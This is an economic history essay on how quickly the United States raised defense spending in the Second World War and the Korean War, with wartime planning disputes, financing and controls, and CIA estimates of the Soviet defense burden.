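The shares below are defense spending, from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment*, divided by GDP, from DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*. Both figures are for calendar years.

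| Year | Defense spending ($ billion) | GDP ($ billion) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 1.7 | 93.4 | 1.8% |
| 1940 | 2.8 | 102.9 | 2.7% |
| 1941 | 15.4 | 129.3 | 11.9% |
| 1942 | 53.5 | 166.0 | 32.2% |
| 1943 | 86.8 | 203.1 | 42.7% |
| 1944 | 97.3 | 224.4 | 43.3% |
| 1945 | 84.8 | 228.0 | 37.2% |

After Germany defeated France in June 1940, Congress voted large sums for defense that summer, but defense spending for the year stayed below 3% of GDP. It reached 11.9% in 1941, although the United States was at peace until the attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7. The share rose by 20 percentage points in 1942 and by another 10 in 1943, then leveled off.

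The share more than quadrupled in 1941 and less than tripled in 1942, so its growth rate was highest before the country entered the war. The early increase looks slow only in percentage points. The share peaked in 1944, three years after Pearl Harbor and four after the fall of France. But the 1943 share was less than a percentage point lower, so two years is a fairer measure of how long the increase after Pearl Harbor took.

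Treasury outlays by fiscal year give a lower and later curve. A Congressional Research Service report on how the United States has paid for its wars puts military outlays at 5.6% of GDP in fiscal 1941, 17.8% in 1942, 37.0% in 1943 and a peak of 37.9% in 1944. The service's report on war costs gives a slightly lower peak of 37.5%, in 1945.

### Wartime ceilings in other countries

Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all gave up a larger share of their output than the United States did. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, compiled these estimates of military spending as a percentage of national income:

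| Country | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Italy | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – |

The Soviet figures use 1937 prices and the others use the prices of each year. Britain's are a little high by comparison because they are based on national income excluding depreciation. Harrison thinks Germany probably reached three-quarters in 1944, just before its economy collapsed.

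The United States mobilized quickly, but some other countries were faster. Its largest two-year shift was 31 or 32 percentage points, compared with 38 in Britain, 43 in Japan and 44 in the Soviet Union. Across the major economies, government spending rose by an average of 15% of GDP in the first full year of war, according to the Economics Observatory. American spending rose by about 20% of GDP in 1942.

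Military spending can also rise as a share of GDP because the economy is shrinking. Soviet GDP fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942, partly because Germany occupied territory where some 62 million people had lived. Applying Harrison's military shares to the GDP estimates from the same source suggests that Soviet military spending more than doubled in real terms while the rest of GDP fell by roughly two-thirds. The United States could outspend its enemies while spending a much smaller share of its GDP. Its economy in 1943 was more than three times the size of Germany's, so 42% of American output was about twice as much as 70% of German output.

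Historians once explained the different ceilings by how close a country was to the fighting and how tightly its government planned the economy. Harrison rejects both explanations. Italy stayed at about a fifth of output even with the front line on its own soil, and Japan had a highly centralized economy but mobilized late. Both depended on imported fuel and materials that the Allies cut off. Britain also relied on imports, but it had American aid and the shipping, transport and administration to keep imports coming. Britain's 55% suggests that the United States could have gone above 43% if its survival had depended on it.

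### Contracts, conversion and controls

In 1940 the armed forces could not say what they needed, because nobody had told them what kind of war to expect. Robert Nathan, who had headed the Commerce Department's national income division, joined the government's new defense commission that year. In *Robert R. Nathan Oral History Interview* (Johnson 1989), he recalled that the commission's researchers estimated what the country could produce at full employment and worked back to the materials required. They concluded that the country needed another 10 million tons of steelmaking capacity. Steel companies, which were using only 60% to 65% of their capacity, thought this was crazy. They agreed to expand after the government threatened to build the mills itself, and in return they got assured orders and faster tax write-offs. Nathan was recalling events from almost fifty years earlier and was sometimes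 vague about dates.

The government paid directly for many other plants. A company that built an explosives factory with its own money risked owning a nearly worthless plant after the war. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency created in August 1940, removed that risk by financing factories and leasing them to the companies that ran them. The armed forces also lent money to contractors. Congress later taxed excess profits at 90%, which let the government pay companies generously for speed and recover much of the money afterward.

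Existing factories were slower to convert. Executives in many industries feared losing customers to rivals that kept making civilian goods, according to Tassava. Nathan recalled carmakers asking for three more months to use up their engines, and then for another month because they still had carburetors and springs. The War Production Board stopped civilian car production in February 1942. Because the ban applied to every company at once, none could gain customers by delaying conversion. Nathan said the industry then converted very quickly.

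The board issued similar bans on refrigerators and other durable goods. According to the College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part Three*, the first official estimate of GNP, in January 1942, had suggested that the country could meet a proposed $56 billion defense budget for 1943 by cutting consumer durables by 70%, business investment by 80% and basic consumer goods by only 4%.

War workers now earned more than they could find to buy, and without controls they would have bid up the prices of the goods that remained. The Office of Price Administration set legal maximum prices for most goods. Because scarce goods sell out quickly when their prices are held down, it also issued ration coupons, which buyers needed in addition to money for goods such as sugar, meat and gasoline. People saved much of the income they could not spend, and the Treasury borrowed a large part of it.

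Taxes rose from 6.8% of GDP in fiscal 1940 to 20.9% in fiscal 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service, as the income tax became a mass tax for the first time. Even so, the deficit reached 30.3% of GDP in fiscal 1943. War bonds for ordinary savers covered about a quarter of the borrowing. The Federal Reserve bought government bonds with new money to keep interest rates low, a policy that would normally cause high inflation. With price controls in place, inflation fell from 7.4% in fiscal 1942 to 2.5% in fiscal 1945. It reached 10.4% in fiscal 1947, after most of the controls had ended.

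### The feasibility dispute of 1942

After Pearl Harbor, appropriations were no longer scarce. Nathan recalled that in the fall of 1941 the services had thought a request for $300 million or $500 million was very bold, and that soon afterward they were asking for $5 billion, $10 billion or $20 billion. In January 1942 President Roosevelt announced goals of 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks for that year. The Army, the Navy and the merchant shipping program each placed orders with little regard for the others.

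Nathan became chairman of the War Production Board's three-member Planning Committee, and Simon Kuznets headed its research. Kuznets had taught Nathan economics and had directed the first official estimates of American national income in the 1930s. The two men used national income accounts to check whether the economy could produce what the military had ordered. They estimated total output at full employment, subtracted what civilians and essential industries needed, and compared the remainder with the cost of all the military's orders. They also checked the orders against supplies of steel, copper and aluminum.

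According to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946), the committee met in February 1942 to discuss the first estimates of what the economy could produce. These were about $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942 and $60 billion in 1943. Soldiers' pay and food would take another $7 billion and then $10 billion. In December 1941 the plans for 1942 had totaled a feasible $35 billion, but by February new orders for ships, factories and aid to allies had raised them to $47 billion. Donald Nelson, the board's chairman, decided to aim for $47 billion anyway.

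Nathan and Kuznets thought that if the services ordered more than the economy could make, the output of finished weapons would fall. Some factories would get materials early and make parts that had nothing to go with them. Nathan's examples were aircraft without wings and tanks without treads. Steel might also go into new plants that would then have no steel to process. By September the committee expected steel supplies to fall 11% short of requirements in the last quarter of 1942, even on optimistic assumptions. Copper requirements through the end of 1943 were about 20% above supply.

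On September 3 the committee agreed to send Nelson a longer analysis by Kuznets and to ask that the full board consider it. It also wanted a high-level body to set production and strategy together. Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran supply for the Army, objected to the whole proposal. According to Nathan, Somervell complained that the same young theorists who had demanded bigger goals now wanted to shrink them, and said that anything missed in 1942 could be finished in 1943 or 1944. Somervell concluded that the report should be "kept from the eyes of thoughtful men", which Nathan called a non sequitur in his reply.

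Somervell had a reasonable case for ambitious goals, since nobody knew how much the economy could produce and an easy target might have left some capacity unused. But accepting delays did not solve the problem of mismatched parts, and which weapons were late depended on what factories and suppliers happened to produce.

The full board took up the analysis on October 6. Two days later Kuznets proposed a 1943 program of $75 billion, about 23% less than the existing $97 billion, which included unfinished work from 1942. Aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies came to about $49 billion, so protecting them meant cutting everything else from $48 billion to $26 billion. Kuznets also suggested a version that the military might find easier to accept. The official goals would stay the same, but the board would schedule production as if each year's goals would be met three months late. Somervell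 had already admitted that the 1942 program would probably run about that far behind.

In late November 1942 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reduced the 1943 program to about $80 billion and put off part of the rest until 1944. The reduced program was about 18% below the $97 billion total and 7% above what Kuznets had proposed.

Kuznets's estimate for 1943 held up well. Defense spending that year was $86.8 billion. Subtracting the $10 billion the committee had expected for pay and food leaves about $77 billion for munitions and construction. The true figure was probably lower, because the armed forces had grown to nine million, far more than the planners had assumed. But the estimates from February look too cautious. The same subtraction for 1942 leaves about $46 billion, well above the $40 billion the committee had thought feasible. Prices rose and definitions have since changed, so this is only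 a rough check, but it gives some support to Somervell's view that the economy could do more than the economists expected.

Even the skeptics overestimated how many of some individual weapons, such as aircraft, factories could make. When the military proposed raising the 1943 aircraft goal from 125,000 to 131,000, committee members at the October meeting doubted that factories could make more than 112,000. Factories made about 86,000 that year.

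Nathan also remembered working out before Pearl Harbor that the military could take at most 40% to 45% of total output for a sustained period. The actual peak was 43%. However, hindsight may have brought the figure he remembered closer to the actual one, and planners who believed in such a ceiling helped keep the program under it.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who ran the wartime price controls, thought it impossible to exaggerate the importance of this work. Galbraith (2018), in *Nathan, Robert Roy (Born 1908)*, added that the Germans had no comparable analysis and greatly underestimated what they could produce. Harrison's figures make the claim that they underestimated their capacity doubtful, because Germany was already devoting 52% of its output to the war in 1941. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) treats the dispute as key to how large the armed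 forces became, alongside the need to supply allies and the American preference for fighting with machines.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

A smaller program still needed a way to get steel to the right factory at the right time. The priority ratings that the Manhattan Project relied on did not limit how many orders could receive a high rating, so companies hoarded materials. In September 1942, the Planning Committee heard an inventory study that attributed the hoarding to reliance on ratings, the armed services' misuse of them, and military loans that let contractors build up stocks.

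During 1942 the board tried having each factory apply to it directly for materials. Officials had to judge thousands of separate requests without knowing how the parts would fit together. On September 3, at the meeting where it approved sending Kuznets's analysis to Nelson, the Planning Committee recommended that materials instead pass down from the agency that wanted a weapon to the company that assembled it, and from there to the makers of its parts.

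The Controlled Materials Plan, which the War Production Board announced in November 1942, allotted steel, copper and aluminum each quarter, including the Manhattan Project's supply. The board compared all the agencies' requirements with the expected supply before dividing it among them. If the Navy received 1 million tons of steel, it might allot 50,000 tons to a shipyard, which would pass on 5,000 tons to the company making its boilers. Agencies could not allot more than they had received, so they discovered that a program was too large while allotting materials, before shortages stopped an assembly line.

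Allotting three metals was enough to control weapons production because almost every weapon needed at least one of them. Ships, guns and tanks depended on steel, aircraft on aluminum and ammunition on copper. Thomas Blaisdell, a member of the Planning Committee, supported the method but worried that the armed forces would exceed their allotments or describe their needs too vaguely for the board to check. He warned that the method would also need better production schedules and inventory controls.

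The plan began operating in the spring of 1943 and took full effect that July. Defense spending for 1943 as a whole was already close to its peak share. The plan therefore helped run the war economy at its peak, but it cannot explain the jump in spending in 1942, which happened under a much messier system.

### Idle capacity and forgone consumption

The United States entered the war with unusually large spare capacity. Unemployment in 1940 was 14.6%, according to the Congressional Research Service, so for a time defense production could grow without taking resources from civilians.

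National accounts show roughly when that ended. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes how many percentage points defense added to each year's economic growth. Subtracting that figure from total growth, from the bureau's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*, leaves the contribution of everything else. The figures adjust for inflation, and rounding affects the last digit.

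| Year | Growth in real GDP | Points from defense | Points from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 8.8% | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| 1941 | 17.7% | 11.3 | 6.4 |
| 1942 | 18.9% | 29.4 | −10.5 |
| 1943 | 17.0% | 20.2 | −3.1 |

In 1941 defense and civilian output both grew. In 1942 about a third of the increase in defense output came from reducing other output, and in 1943 about 15% did. By then, nondefense output had fallen roughly to its 1939 level. Americans had given up the gains of the recovery and many durable goods, but their standard of living was not far below its prewar level.

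Defense spending in 1943 equaled about 59% of total 1941 output, after adjusting for inflation. If the economy had stayed at its 1941 size, spending that much on defense would have required everything else to shrink by more than half.

Reemployment explains only part of the growth. Hiring everyone who was unemployed in 1940 would have increased employment by about 17%, but real GDP rose by 77% between 1940 and 1944. Over the same years the armed forces grew to more than 11 million people, exceeding the number unemployed in 1940. Factories hired women, students and retired people, and ran longer hours. Industry also used new machines and plants, along with capacity that had stood idle during the Depression.

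### Productivity and the reliability of wartime GDP

Many accounts of the war credit mobilization with making American industry more productive. Shipyards and aircraft plants came to need far less labor to build the same design, and the government left behind a large stock of modern factories. The economist Robert Gordon finds that the capital available to business fell 7.4% between 1930 and 1944 if government-owned plants and highways are excluded, but rose 28% if they are included.

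The economic historian Alexander Field argues that the war damaged productivity. His measure, output from a given amount of labor and capital combined, fell in manufacturing as a whole during the war and was still lower in 1948 than in 1941. Companies had abruptly switched from products they knew well to unfamiliar ones, often with interrupted supplies. Much of what they learned about building bombers was of little use once orders for bombers ended.

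The Planning Committee's records fit Field's account. Besides the hoarded materials, members complained in September 1942 that factories were still making weapons that combat had shown to be obsolete, and that unnecessary construction was the greatest waste of resources. Field's finding is compatible with Gordon's, since a country can add factories and workers so quickly that total output rises sharply while each of them produces less. A government that wants the most output within two or three years may find that acceptable. The lower productivity also means that doubling spending during a rush may buy much less than double the goods.

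The economist Robert Higgs doubts the output figures. GDP uses prices to add up different goods, and wartime prices were unreliable measures of value. The government was the only buyer of most weapons, price controls held down the official cost of consumer goods, and the draft set soldiers' pay. Higgs also argues that low unemployment was a poor sign of prosperity when the government had drafted so many men. Officials at the Bureau of Economic Analysis have acknowledged a related problem, according to the Congressional Research Service. At one point in the war, the unexplained part of their data was as large as a sixth of GDP.

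Kuznets had raised a more basic objection before the war. He wanted to subtract spending on arms from national income because it did not add to people's welfare, as Econlib's *Highlight from Diane Coyle's GDP* (2014) recounts. Under that definition, the economy would have appeared to shrink in 1942 even though its factories were producing more than ever. Kuznets's definition was a better guide to how well people lived, but including arms was much more useful for deciding how many tanks the country could build.

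These doubts affect estimates of wartime growth more than the 43% share. Harrison calculated the American share for 1944 as 42% at wartime prices and 45% at 1958 prices. Higgs's objections could move the share in either direction. The 43% figure overstates the resources the war used if the government overpaid for weapons, but understates them if draftees earned less than they would have demanded as volunteers.

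## American rearmament during the Korean War

North Korean troops invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950. Over the next three years, American defense spending rose by about nine percentage points of GDP, to a peak of 13% or 14% depending on the series. That was less than a quarter of the rise during the Second World War, but the economy had far less slack to begin with. Unemployment was 5% in the second quarter of 1950, about a third of the 1940 rate. In *The Korean Expansion*, Hickman (1955) found that the buildup was closest in size to that of 1940 and 1941, when the United States was still neutral. National security spending was 10.9% of GNP in 1941 and 11.3% in 1951.

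### NSC-68

The plan for a large military buildup predated the war. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, about three years earlier than American experts had thought possible, and the Chinese Communists took power that October. On January 31, 1950, President Truman ordered the development of a hydrogen bomb and a review of American strategy. A ten-member group from the State and Defense Departments, led by the State Department's Paul Nitze, sent him its report on April 7. The report became known by its National Security Council file number, NSC-68.

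NSC 68, drafted by Paul Nitze's group, argued that the Soviet Union sought to dominate the world and would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. It called for a rapid buildup of both conventional and atomic forces but left out the cost. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (2000), the group's best estimate was about $40 billion a year, roughly 14% of GDP at the time and three times the $13 billion limit that Defense Secretary Louis Johnson had promised Truman he would keep to. Secretary of State Dean Acheson later said that the omission "was not an oversight". Stating the cost could have led to the paper's rejection, and Acheson wanted it to "bludgeon the mass mind of top government".

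The paper estimated that in an emergency the United States could devote more than 50% of GNP to "these purposes". In the full passage, the phrase covers military spending, foreign aid and investment, which together were already taking 22% of GNP. The magazine's shortened excerpt makes the 50% look like a figure for military spending alone.

Truman did not act on the paper that spring. He asked the National Security Council for a list of programs and their probable cost, and said he would not "buy a pig in a poke". According to Ojserkis's *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, Truman sent Congress the lowest military budget request since 1945 in May and asked Johnson to look for another $500 million to cut. A Senate subcommittee proposed raising the budget to $15.6 billion, still far below what Nitze's group had in mind. Truman approved NSC-68 only in September, three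 months after the invasion.

In 1951 Truman told Congress that the buildup should have come even without the war, and probably would have, on a smaller scale. But in January 1953 he told a journalist that without Stalin's mistake in allowing the invasion, the United States would have disarmed completely, as it had after the First World War. Ojserkis finds the later version closer to the truth, and Truman's attempt to trim the budget in May 1950 supports that view. An alarming plan, endorsed by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had not been enough to raise spending. The plan may still have saved time after the war began in June, because officials already had a case for rearming and a rough idea of how large the buildup should be.

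### Budget authority and outlays

Fiscal 1951 began on July 1, 1950, six days after the invasion, so the budget records separate prewar from wartime money unusually well. The dollar figures and outlay shares below come from the Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024). The budget authority shares are approximate and use the same fiscal-year GDP.

| Fiscal year | Pentagon budget authority ($ billion) | Share of GDP | Pentagon outlays ($ billion) | Share of GDP | All national defense outlays, share of GDP |
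|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 14.1 | 5.0% | 11.7 | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| 1951 | 47.5 | 14.5% | 19.6 | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| 1952 | 60.2 | 16.8% | 38.7 | 10.8% | 12.9% |
| 1953 | 48.6 | 12.7% | 43.4 | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| 1954 | 34.3 | 8.9% | 40.1 | 10.3% | 12.7% |

Defense budget authority more than tripled in the first year, while outlays rose by about two-thirds. Budget authority peaked in fiscal 1952 and outlays a year later. Congress approved much of the fiscal 1951 funding in supplemental bills and passed the largest after Chinese troops entered the war in late 1950.

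The last column adds defense work outside the Pentagon, including nuclear weapons production. This total rose by 8.9 percentage points in three years. The Congressional Research Service puts the rise at 9.1 points, from 5.0% to 14.1%. Hickman used calendar years and GNP, and found 14.1% in both 1952 and 1953. Spending therefore reached its plateau within two years of the invasion by calendar year, but took three by fiscal year.

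National defense spending as a share of GDP grew by about 41% a year between fiscal 1950 and fiscal 1953. NASA's share grew at the same rate in the early 1960s, but from a base about one thirty-fifth as large. In fiscal 1952 alone, the defense share rose by 5.7 percentage points, more than seven times NASA's share at its peak.

The gap between budget authority and outlays gives a rough measure of the delay, since the Pentagon's tables do not include obligations. In the three years to June 1953, Congress granted $156 billion and the Pentagon paid out $102 billion. The remaining roughly $55 billion, more than a year of outlays, included both money committed to contracts but not yet paid and money the services had not yet committed.

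Most of the delay was in procurement, the purchase of weapons and equipment. These figures are in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Procurement, budget authority | Procurement, outlays | Military personnel, outlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 1951 | 22.3 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 1952 | 29.4 | 11.3 | 11.4 |
| 1953 | 20.8 | 16.7 | 11.8 |
| 1954 | 9.6 | 15.2 | 11.3 |
| 1955 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 11.0 |

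The services could draft men and recall reservists much faster than factories could deliver aircraft. Active-duty forces grew from 1.46 million in 1950 to 3.25 million in 1951, and personnel spending had almost peaked by fiscal 1952. In fiscal 1951 the Pentagon received six times as much procurement authority as the year before, but its procurement outlays rose by only $1.4 billion.

### The war in Korea and the wider buildup

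Only part of this money paid for the fighting. The United States also sent four divisions to Germany, where its occupation troops had until then mostly kept public order. It expanded the Strategic Air Command, its long-range bomber force, and built what were then the world's largest nuclear weapons plants. It also paid for industrial capacity that it did not immediately need. Officials thought a wider war might come, and spare factories would let them expand production quickly without stockpiling weapons that would soon be out of date.

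The accounts do not cleanly separate spending on the war from spending on the general buildup. A division trained for Korea could later go to Germany, and a new ammunition plant could supply forces in both places. The Korean War Educator's *Cost of the Korean War* quotes Richard Miller's estimate that the added cost for fiscal 1951 to 1953 was $678 billion in prices at the time of writing. Miller linked $390 billion of this (58%) directly to Korea and $216 billion to a mixture of the war and the general buildup, which leaves about $72 billion for indirect costs. Miller called the division a rough approximation. Depending on how much of the mixed category is counted as war spending, the war's share of the total could be anywhere from a little over half to around 90%.

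The war accounts for less of the increase under other methods. The Congressional Research Service counts only spending above a trend line, and its estimate of 4.2% of GDP in 1952 is about half of the 8.2-point rise in military outlays since 1950. A third method measures how much of the increase remained after the fighting stopped. In fiscal 1957, four years after the armistice, national defense spending was still 9.8% of GDP. So 4.9 points of the 8.9-point rise outlasted the war, although some of the later spending reflected decisions by the next president.

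Rearmament apart from the war probably took 4% or 5% of GDP at the peak. A government could fund AI heavily without being at war, so using the full nine points as a precedent for AI would overstate what the Korean case shows about peacetime spending.

Ojserkis would attribute even more of the buildup to the Soviet threat. He identifies June 25 to September 19, 1950 as the decisive period and argues that Truman was worried mainly about Soviet conventional forces in central Europe. The invasion mattered because it showed that Soviet leaders would let an ally use force. His argument is persuasive about what Truman wanted the forces for, but the public was paying for them during a war that many people expected to spread. In the first week of 1951, the *Wall Street Journal* described the year ahead as part of an arms race to avert or fight a third world war. Support for spending 4% or 5% of GDP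 on general rearmament might have been much weaker without American casualties in Korea.

### Private buying and the inflation of 1950

Hickman (1955) showed in *Government Expenditures and Government Controls* that the sharp rise in prices after the invasion came too early for the defense budget to explain it. Seasonally adjusted government spending in the third quarter of 1950 was no higher than in the second. Federal, state and local governments together ran a surplus of 5.9% of GNP in the third quarter, taking more out of the economy than they put in.

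Households and companies remembered the shortages of the Second World War, and many bought cars, appliances and materials while they could still get them. The first wave of buying came in the summer of 1950. Wholesale prices then rose only slightly in October and November, before a second wave began in December, soon after China entered the war. Prices peaked in the first quarter of 1951. Banks helped finance the buying, and their loans grew by $7.5 billion in the second half of 1950, even though the government had tightened the terms for mortgages and consumer credit.

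Hickman's case is strongest for the summer, when consumer purchases jumped and defense deliveries had barely changed. It is weaker for the fourth quarter, when, by Hickman's own account, government spending and business inventories made up all of the growth in GNP. Some of those inventories were probably unfinished military orders. *Why Does GDP Move Before Government Spending?* (Briganti, Brunet and Sellemi, 2026) explains why government spending and business inventories are hard to tell apart. The national accounts record work on a military aircraft as private inventory until the company delivers it, and only then as government spending. The paper's own measure, which combines budget authority with data on military contracts, ran three to four quarters ahead of government spending in the national accounts.

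Because of this accounting problem, "private" buying in late 1950 included some early effects of rearmament. Hickman recognized the problem, so it does not overturn his finding, and his main point still holds for the first few months. A government can set off inflation by announcing a large program, well before it has spent much on it.

The buying stopped almost as abruptly as it had started. In 1951 consumers were already well stocked, thought prices were too high and saved more of their income. Hickman credited the stable prices that followed mainly to consumers, and partly to taxes and controls on investment. He also thought consumers could save so much in 1951 partly because they had bought so heavily before.

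### The Defense Production Act and the return of controls

Most of the government's emergency economic powers from the Second World War had lapsed by 1950. Truman asked Congress for new ones in July and signed the Defense Production Act on September 8. The act let the government require companies to fill defense orders first and divide scarce materials among users. The government could also lend money to companies, guarantee their loans, or promise to buy the output of a new plant. Congress added the power to control wages and prices, which Truman had not requested because he hoped to rely on taxes and credit limits.

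Parts of the act are still in force. The Department of Defense planned to spend $300 million to $400 million a year, adjusted for inflation, on purchases under it from fiscal 2026 to 2029.

The government also encouraged companies to build plants by letting them write off the cost faster. Normally a company deducts the cost of a factory from its taxable profits over the factory's useful life. Under the 1950 tax law, officials could certify a plant as necessary for defense, and its owner could then deduct the certified part of the cost over five years. For a $10 million plant with a useful life of 20 years, a company would ordinarily deduct $500,000 a year, but with a certificate for the full cost it could deduct $2 million. At a tax rate of 50%, that would lower its taxes by an extra $750,000 a year for five years. It would pay the money back over the next fifteen years, when it had no deductions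 left, so the benefit was similar to an interest-free loan. The company also took less risk, because it recovered much of its money before defense orders could fall off.

In July 1951 the government revived the wartime Controlled Materials Plan. Hickman found that the allocation of materials held back investment in nondefense industries from the middle of that year. A general freeze on wages and prices had begun in January 1951, too late to stop most of the inflation. The prospect of a freeze may have added to inflation, since some sellers probably raised their prices early so they wouldn't be frozen at a low level. Unlike in the Second World War, the government did not ration consumer goods.

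### Paying with taxes

Truman wanted to pay for the buildup without large deficits, and he mostly did. The Revenue Act of 1950 brought back the income tax rates of the Second World War and raised about 1.3% of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service. An excess profits tax followed later that year, and the Revenue Act of 1951 raised another 1.9% of GDP. The figures below, also from the service, are shares of GDP. Nonmilitary outlays exclude interest on the debt.

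| Fiscal year | Military outlays | Nonmilitary outlays | Tax revenue | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5.0% | 8.8% | 14.4% | −1.1% |
| 1951 | 7.3% | 5.4% | 16.1% | +1.9% |
| 1952 | 13.2% | 4.9% | 19.0% | −0.4% |
| 1953 | 14.1% | 4.9% | 18.6% | −1.7% |

The tax increases explain only part of the surplus of fiscal 1951. Tax revenue rose by 1.7 points of GDP that year, but nonmilitary outlays fell by 3.4 points, partly because GDP was growing so fast. The 1951 tax law contributed nothing, since Congress passed it in October, after the fiscal year had ended. The surplus also depended on slow procurement, because the new taxes came in a year or two before most of the bills for weapons.

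The budget change from fiscal 1950 to fiscal 1952 is a better test of how the government funded rearmament. Military outlays rose by 8.2 points. Taxes rose by 4.6 points and nonmilitary outlays fell by 3.9, which together more than covered the increase. The government never came close to covering its military buildup this way during the Second World War.

Economic growth made the burden easier to bear. Real GDP grew by about 23% between fiscal 1950 and fiscal 1953. Nondefense output, estimated roughly by subtracting national defense from each year's total, grew by 9% in fiscal 1951, shrank by between 1% and 2% in fiscal 1952 and grew by 4% in fiscal 1953. It was therefore about 11% higher at the peak of the buildup than before the war. Americans gave up part of the gains from a boom, whereas in 1942 nondefense output had fallen sharply.

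### The stretch-out

Nitze's group had treated 1954 as the year of greatest danger. After China entered the war, the National Security Council brought the target for American readiness forward to mid-1952. By late 1951 it was clear that industry would miss this date by a wide margin. While preparing the fiscal 1953 budget, the administration decided to spread production over a longer period, a decision that became known as the stretch-out. The Air Force, for example, would reach its goal of 143 wings (large units of aircraft) about a year later than the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted.

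Procurement spending lagged behind appropriations partly because machine tools were scarce and the services kept changing the designs of new jet aircraft and engines. By June 1952 Congress had provided $51.6 billion for procurement over two years, but the Pentagon had paid out only $15.1 billion. Britain had similar trouble. Briganti and colleagues quote Winston Churchill, who told Parliament in December 1951 that the government would not manage to spend the £1,250 million planned for that year and that he had never seen a munitions program that did not fall behind.

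Truman also had economic and political reasons to slow down. The budget surplus had disappeared, and Congress had approved much less than the $10 billion tax increase he requested in 1951. A higher peak in production would have required larger deficits or deeper cuts in civilian goods. Truce talks had begun in Korea that July, and the Soviet attack many people had feared in the winter had not come. Spreading out production also had a military advantage, because weapons were improving quickly. An air force that bought all its jets in 1952 would have had an old fleet by 1955 and left its suppliers with little work.

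These causes make it hard to say what set the peak. A shortage of appropriations was plainly not limiting procurement in fiscal 1952. Procurement outlays still rose by 48% in fiscal 1953, so factories were catching up. But new procurement authority fell by 29% that year and by more than half the next, which left factories with fewer orders to fill later. With more money and the original deadlines, spending might have climbed for another year or two. The peak of about 14% of GDP is therefore better evidence of how fast the United States could rearm than of how much it could have spent.

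### Defense spending after 1953

An armistice ended the fighting on July 27, 1953, just after the peak fiscal year closed. President Eisenhower, who had taken office that January, wanted a cheaper defense that relied more on nuclear weapons. Budget authority fell to $30.4 billion in fiscal 1955, half its 1952 level. Outlays fell more slowly, to $35.2 billion, because the Pentagon was still paying for weapons it had ordered during the war.

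The military did not shrink back to its prewar size after the war. Defense spending was 10.5% of GDP in fiscal 1955, stayed just under 10% for the rest of the decade and was 9.0% in 1960. The United States still had 2.5 million people on active duty that year, a million more than in 1950, and had taken on long-term commitments in Germany, Korea and Japan.

By fiscal 1965, shortly before the large increases for Vietnam, defense's share of the economy had fallen to 7.1%. Almost all the decline after 1955 came from economic growth. After adjusting for inflation, Pentagon spending was nearly as high in 1965 as in 1955, and more than twice as high as in 1950.

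## The Soviet defense burden

The United States halved its defense burden between 1953 and 1965, while the Soviet Union kept its own high for much longer. In its last estimates, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put defense at 14% to 16% of Soviet GNP from 1960 to 1990, about the share the United States reached only at the peak of its Korean War buildup. These figures come from James Noren in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. He worked on the estimates and later wrote a history of them with Noel Firth.

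The same series starts at 24% in 1951, during a military buildup under Stalin, and falls to 14% by 1959, after Khrushchev had sent millions of soldiers home. It doesn't show a rise from a low peacetime base, so the Soviet case is little help in estimating how fast a state can raise spending. The case is still the best evidence of how long a state that controls its economy can keep up heavy military spending.

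### Estimates from 3% to 17%

Until 1989 the Soviet government published a single figure for defense in its annual budget. In 1980 it was 17.1 billion rubles, or 2.8% of GNP. In an article for the Hoover Institution, Harrison points out that the population spent more than this on sugar and sweets in state shops. In March 1989 Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov still put the figure at 3%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. On May 30 Mikhail Gorbachev told the legislature that the true figure was 77.3 billion rubles, which is 8.4% of GDP. The magazine reported the share as 9%.

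The CIA's estimates of the Soviet defense burden more than doubled over fifteen years. In *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975), the CIA put defense at less than 8% of GNP. It raised the figure sharply in May 1976 and raised it again in *Rubles* (1985), a set of papers for the White House.

| CIA estimate | Years covered | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| April 1975 | 1973–74 | 6–8% |
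| May 1976 | 1970–75 | 11–13% |
| October 1985, in 1970 prices | 1965–84 | 13–14% |
| October 1985, in current prices | Early 1980s | 14–16% |
| Late 1980s, with the Defense Intelligence Agency | Late 1980s | 15–17% |

The 1976 revision changed the trend in the estimated defense share as well as its level. In the 1975 report, the share had fallen from 15% in 1951 to 6% in 1974, so the economy appeared to be growing faster than defense spending. After the revision, *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* found an almost constant share from 1967 to 1977.

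Others in Washington had already doubted the lower figures. An official at the Department of Defense (1975) thought the burden was more likely between 10% and 20%. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, agreed when a senator asked whether the Soviets had been consistently spending 15%.

### Counting weapons and pricing them

The CIA ignored the Soviet budget and built its own estimate of defense spending. Analysts used intelligence to estimate how many soldiers, missiles, ships and other items the Soviet forces had or bought each year, multiplied each quantity by a price, and added up the results. They were fairly confident about soldiers' pay and large visible weapons, which made up about half of spending outside research. Research, maintenance and general support were much harder to observe.

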